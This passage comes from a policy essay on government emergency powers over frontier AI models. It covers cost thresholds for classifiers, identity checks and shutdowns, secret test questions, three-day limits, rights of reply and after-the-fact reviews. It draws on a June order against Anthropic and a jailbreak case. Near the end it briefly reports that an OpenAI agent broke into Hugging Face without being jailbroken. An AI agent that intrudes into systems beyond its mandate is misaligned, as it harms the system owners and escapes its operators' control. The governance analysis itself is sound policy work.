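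Intermediate steps change when a shutdown makes sense. Suppose an attack would cost 1,000 and officials can respond in three ways, with the invented costs and effects below. The last column gives the chance of an attack above which each response is better than the one before it.

| Response | Cost | Share of the loss prevented | Best choice when the chance of attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier | 2 | 50% | 0.4% |
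| Identity checks | 10 | 80% | 2.7% |
| Shutdown | 40 | 95% | 20% |

Moving from identity checks to a shutdown costs another 30 and prevents another 150 of the loss, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of the loss is above 30/150, or 20%. An official whose only options are a shutdown and nothing should shut the model down at about 4%. Between 4% and 20%, that official imposes the most expensive response because nobody has prepared a cheaper one. The June order may have been such a case, since Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality. WHO had a similar problem when it could only declare an emergency or say nothing.

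The steps have to be ready before a crisis, so a government could ask developers to build identity checks and show that they can switch off one risky function without withdrawing the whole model. This would cost money, and privacy advocates would have good reason to object if companies kept the identity records for other purposes.

### Triggers, time limits and the right to reply

Publishing the triggers for an intervention lets a company prepare and lets outsiders check whether officials followed their own rule. It also lets a careless developer see how close to the line it can go. A government can reduce that problem by publishing the pass mark and keeping the questions secret, as examiners do. The June executive order keeps the whole test classified and merely permits the NSA to share its assessments with developers "as appropriate". The public therefore can't know what a "covered" model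 can do, and neither can an allied government that depends on it, unless US officials choose to explain.

The June order against Anthropic ran "until further notice". With a three-day limit, officials would have had to renew it five times, giving a reason each time, to keep it in force for 18 days. The American terrorism bulletins show how renewal can become a habit, so each extension should require stronger evidence. A credible report might be enough for the first three days, and a successful reproduction of the jailbreak might be enough for the following week, but anything longer might require a published severity rating. Officials should also say what the end of an order means, because people can mistake its expiry for an all clear.

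A right of reply is most useful when the company has evidence the government lacks. Anthropic needed less than a day to show that another model could do what Amazon had reported. A company's reply should go to the assessors as well as the politicians. The restriction can stay in force while the assessors read it, so the company gains nothing by dragging out the argument. Restrictions also harm users. The hospitals and banks that used Mythos to find flaws in their own systems had no formal way to tell the Commerce Department what they were losing, and an open letter was a poor substitute.

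The body that rates the danger should be separate from the one that decides what to do, as Britain separates its terrorism threat levels from its security measures. Otherwise officials who want a shutdown will be tempted to rate the danger as high. CNAS says the process it proposes would inform decisions but not make them. Its choice of CAISI and the NSA is less convincing. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order, and the NSA looks for software flaws to use against other countries as well as to fix them. Publishing the rating alongside the decision would help, since officials who overrode their own experts would have to explain why.

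Finally, someone has to go back and check. An order could name the date of its own review, say 90 days after it ends, and the reviewers could start with four questions:

- What danger did officials expect, how likely did they think it was, and by when?
- What had the assessors found at the time?
- Could attackers have done the same harm with other models?
- What did the order cost, including to defenders?

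The third question is the best available check on the prevention paradox. Reviewers should examine a sample of hits and all-clears as well as false alarms and misses, because a government would learn to warn less if it reviewed only its false alarms and to warn more if it reviewed only its misses, which is how intelligence agencies came to overcorrect. Before they look at the outcome, reviewers should use the original file to record how likely harm seemed at the time, so that a sensible warning about a 5% chance of harm doesn't look foolish because none occurred.

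### Whether rules are too slow

Officials could object that attackers will not wait for a rating. AI agents can now break into systems in minutes, and most of the flaws that CISA added to its list in 2025 had been published within the previous month. A government that waits for a full assessment would sometimes act only after the damage was done.

Deciding in advance can also save time. On June 12 officials spent hours pleading with Anthropic, and the two sides still disagreed about what the problem was. A standing rule allowing a three-day restriction after a credible report from a tester on a named list would have let officials act by midday and argue afterwards. US federal judges already work this way in emergencies. They can issue a restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally lasts no more than 14 days, and the other side can ask to have it lifted on two days' notice.

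The objection is stronger for dangers that the rules don't describe. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, nobody had jailbroken it, so a jailbreak scale would not have helped. Any scale covers only the dangers its designers thought of, and AI has repeatedly surprised them. Officials therefore need an emergency power outside the rules, with the same time limit and review as their ordinary powers and a written reason for each use. They will be tempted to call every case exceptional, so the government should publish how often they use the power. If, say, more than one intervention in five relies on it, officials should rewrite the triggers because they no longer fit the dangers.
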